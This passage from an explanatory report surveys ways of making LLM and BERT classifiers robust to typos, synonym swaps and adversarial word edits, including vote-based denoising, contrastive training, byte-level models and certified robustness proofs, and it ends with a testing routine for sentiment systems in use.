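| the kettle is fine, though it takes a while to boil | Positive |

The review gets a positive label by three votes to two. The narrow margin suggests that the review is close to the boundary between positive and negative, and that a person should read it.

Suppose each copy of a borderline review independently has a 60% chance of a positive label. Five copies will then split three to two 58% of the time. For a clear review, with a 95% chance of a positive label, this happens only 2% of the time. If 1,000 of a company's 10,000 reviews are borderline and the rest are clear, about 780 will split this way and people will have to read them. The model will also have to label 50,000 copies instead of 10,000 reviews. The labels of real copies are not independent,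 so the actual numbers would differ. Voting also misses mistakes that the model repeats across copies. If the model takes a sarcastic review literally, all five copies will probably get the same wrong label.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested voting over altered copies of film reviews in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, using Alpaca, an early LLM. Their method, SelfDenoise, hides random words in each copy, then has Alpaca fill the gaps and label the result. The researchers compared it with voting over copies that still had gaps (RanMask) and copies with synonym swaps (SAFER). Two search programs, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, tried to change the labels by altering up to 10% of the words in each review.

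| Method | Accuracy, unedited reviews | Accuracy under DeepWordBug | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Copies with gaps | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| Copies with synonyms | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Copies with filled gaps | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |

Unlike the other two voting methods, filling the gaps did not reduce accuracy on unedited reviews. It also helped under attack, although it beat synonym swaps by only 1.5 points against TextBugger. More than a third of the labels were still wrong under either attack.

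The repair step can change a review's meaning. If the program hides "dull" in "a dull film", the model might fill the gap with "great". In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, a later paper on the same method, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore delete the gaps instead of filling them when the program hides a large share of the words, with the switch set at 60%. They acknowledge that the method is slow, since each copy with filled gaps needs one model call to fill them and another to label the text.

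Voting can't be applied directly to summaries, because five summaries of the factory story will probably all be worded differently and none will have a majority. A program could vote on individual facts instead, and keep "400 jobs" if four summaries include it and one has "40 jobs". But it would first have to decide which sentences state the same fact, and the measures for comparing summaries are unreliable. Voting could also remove a minority view that appeared in only two of the five summaries, even if a fair summary would include it.

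### Training for stability

Developers can also train a model on edited text. *CharBERT* (2020) found that misspellings lowered BERT's performance by more than 30%, and compared three remedies. Training on misspelled text and adding a separate typo corrector both helped moderately, while a version of BERT with added information about characters lost the least performance. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training on text with character noise reduced a measure of the model's response to such noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training with word noise gave the same reduction, so the training edits may not need to match the expected mistakes exactly.

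Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, left BERT unchanged and trained a small network to process its output. BERT represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the network compresses these to 128. During training, a program replaced, deleted or hid 70% of the content words in each sentence. The network then had two goals. One was to reconstruct BERT's numbers for the original sentence from those for the edited one. The other, called contrastive learning, was to match each original with its own edited version and not with other sentences. For one sentence, the contrastive penalty is:

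penalty = −ln(e^(s/0.07) ÷ the sum of e^(sⱼ/0.07) over all edited sentences in the batch)

Here s is the similarity between the original and its own edited version, and sⱼ is its similarity to edited sentence j. With two edited sentences in the batch, similarities of 0.90 to the matching one and 0.50 to the other give a penalty of about 0.003. If the second similarity rises to 0.85, the penalty rises to about 0.40. The network therefore has to keep different sentences apart as well as bring matching ones together.

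The new network's advantage appeared mainly with heavy edits. When the program replaced 90% of the content words with synonyms, similarity to the original was 0.85 with the new network, 0.81 with an existing method called SimCSE and 0.79 with BERT alone. With light edits, all the models did about equally well, though SimCSE was slightly ahead when the program hid 10% or 20% of the content words.

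High similarity after heavy edits may be undesirable, since the edits may have removed the writer's opinion. The researchers also count adverbs as content words, and grammar programs usually classify "not" as an adverb. The training may therefore have taught the network to represent "The film is not good" and "The film is good" similarly, which would harm sentiment analysis.

Heydari and colleagues did not test sentiment or any other practical task. A classifier could use the 128 numbers directly, but the network could not simply be added to an LLM that writes labels or summaries, because such a model processes a separate list of numbers for each token. The segment-based training for summarisers is closer to what a generative model would need, but its benefits were uneven.

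### Models that process bytes

Some newer models process bytes, the units in which computers store text, and so avoid the odd token splits that typos cause. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte, so swapping one letter for another changes only one byte.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) compared an 8-billion-parameter byte-level model, BLT, with Llama 3 models of the same size on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. The researchers damaged the text in five ways, such as deleting 10% of the characters or capitalizing random letters.

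| Model | Training text | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| BLT | The same data | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | About 16 times as much | 80.7% | 64.3% |

(The paper gives BLT's average as 64.3%, but its five separate results average 65.1%, which also fits the paper's claim of an 8-point advantage.)

With equal training data, the byte-level model, BLT, was clearly more robust. But Llama 3.1, which uses tokens, nearly matched it after training on much more text, so a large token-based model may learn most of the same robustness. BLT still lost about 15 points when the text was noisy.

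Other byte-level models show similar advantages, but many are too small for the results to mean much. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.0% on clean and noisy HellaSwag, compared with 27.7% for an ordinary model. Random guessing would score 25%. *BiPhone* (2023) tested more realistic misspellings, influenced by the sounds of a writer's first language, and found the byte-level model ByT5 only slightly more robust than its token-based counterpart. Poor automatic corrections made ByT5 worse.

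Converting an existing model to bytes can reduce its accuracy on clean text. A version of BLT built from Llama 3.1 scored 76.1% on clean HellaSwag, compared with 80.7% for the original. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 66.6%, compared with 83.4%. *Bolmo* (2025) reports a much smaller drop in average score, from 58.3% to 58.2%, although scores on some tasks fell by two or three points.

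These experiments did not test sentiment or summaries. Processing text as bytes would presumably help with typos, but there is no obvious reason it would help with synonyms, negation or mixed opinions.

### Proofs that a label cannot change

A search for damaging edits may miss one that exists, whereas certified robustness is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used voting to prove this for synonym swaps in Amazon and IMDB reviews, with classifiers such as BERT. Later methods cover any replacement words, not just listed synonyms.

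The simplest version uses copies with hidden words. Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy shows a random four of them. If someone changes one word, only the copies that show that word can get a different label. That is 4 ÷ 20, or 20% of the copies. If 90% of the possible copies were labelled positive, at least 70% still will be, so the overall label cannot change. For larger numbers of changed words, the general rule is:

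largest possible loss of votes = 1 − C(n − d, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of words in the review, d is the number changed, k is the number each copy shows, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Two changed words can affect 37% of the copies, which leaves at least 53% positive. Three can affect 51%, so the proof covers at most two changed words.

The proof depends on hiding most of the review. If each copy showed ten of the 20 words, one changed word could affect half the votes, and even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the label stays the same. But four words may be too few to show whether the review is positive, so the votes will be less one-sided and the proof will cover fewer edits.

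*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few certified results for sentiment with an LLM. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and 1,000 edited copies of each SST-2 review. On average, the label was certified against changes to 1.58 words, compared with 1.38 for SelfDenoise and 1.24 for a method that leaves gaps in the copies. CluCERT returns no label when the top two are too close, and a company could then refer the review to a person.

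There are two reasons for caution about the 1.58 figure. First, Wang and colleagues calculated it on reviews that an LLM had shortened by removing the less important words, and an edit to the full review could change which words the LLM keeps. Second, their method fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so changing that word could change the synonym. The proof assumes that a copy stays the same when its changed words are hidden, so the guarantee may not hold as stated.

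Other methods also cover inserted and deleted words. If a program deletes each token with probability q, a formula in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) guarantees that a label with vote share p keeps at least this share after r edits:

p − 1 + qʳ

With p at 95% and q at 90%, the share after five edits is at least 54%, but each copy has lost about nine-tenths of its tokens. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts can lose more tokens and still be classified correctly. It reports that the number of edited texts a typical proof covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This number grows very quickly with the number of edits allowed. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing five replacements instead of none would account for an increase of about that size.

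*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates the most that one character edit can reduce a classifier's decision margin. If the margin is 2.4 and each edit can reduce it by at most 1.0, no two edits can change the label. On news topics, the paper's classifier was correct and provably stable for 38.8% of texts with one edit and 13.9% with two. The classifier was small and far simpler than an LLM.

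A proof that a sentiment label will not change can cover too many edits. If the proof for "This film is good" covers any replacement of one word, it also covers changing "good" to "awful", so the model is guaranteed to label "This film is awful" as positive, which is excessive invariance. Restricting the proof to synonyms avoids this error, but only if the list contains real synonyms, and the guarantee does not cover a paraphrase that changes the whole sentence.

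### A test routine for a system in use

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace testing on the texts that a system processes. The edits used in testing should include some typos in the words that carry the opinion, because Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that typos in informative words hurt BERT's performance more than typos elsewhere. Some steps in the routine below follow from experiments, and others are matters of judgement.

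| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take several hundred of the system's own texts, including mixed reviews and texts from different groups of writers. | Evidence that results vary between tasks and kinds of text. The sample size is a judgement. |
| Add typos, rewordings and irrelevant sentences at realistic rates. | Evidence that heavy noise gives much larger effects than light noise. The mix of edits is a judgement. |
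| Have people check that each edit keeps the right label. | Evidence that bad edits cause many false alarms. |
| Submit the unedited texts again and count the labels that change. | Evidence that repeats alone can produce many changes. The number of repeats is a judgement. |
| Add negated texts and have people label them. | Evidence that models often fail on negation, and that negation does not always reverse the right label. |
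| Send texts with split votes to a person. | Judgement, supported by the link between small margins and changed labels. |
| Repeat the test whenever the model changes. | Evidence that two versions of a model can respond differently to the same noise. Adding new texts each time is a judgement. |

For summaries, people would have to check the main facts instead of a label. This takes longer, so the sample would probably have to be smaller.

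A company can use the same routine to decide whether a remedy is worthwhile. It can run the test with and without the remedy, then compare the flip rate, the accuracy on unedited texts, the results on negation and the cost.
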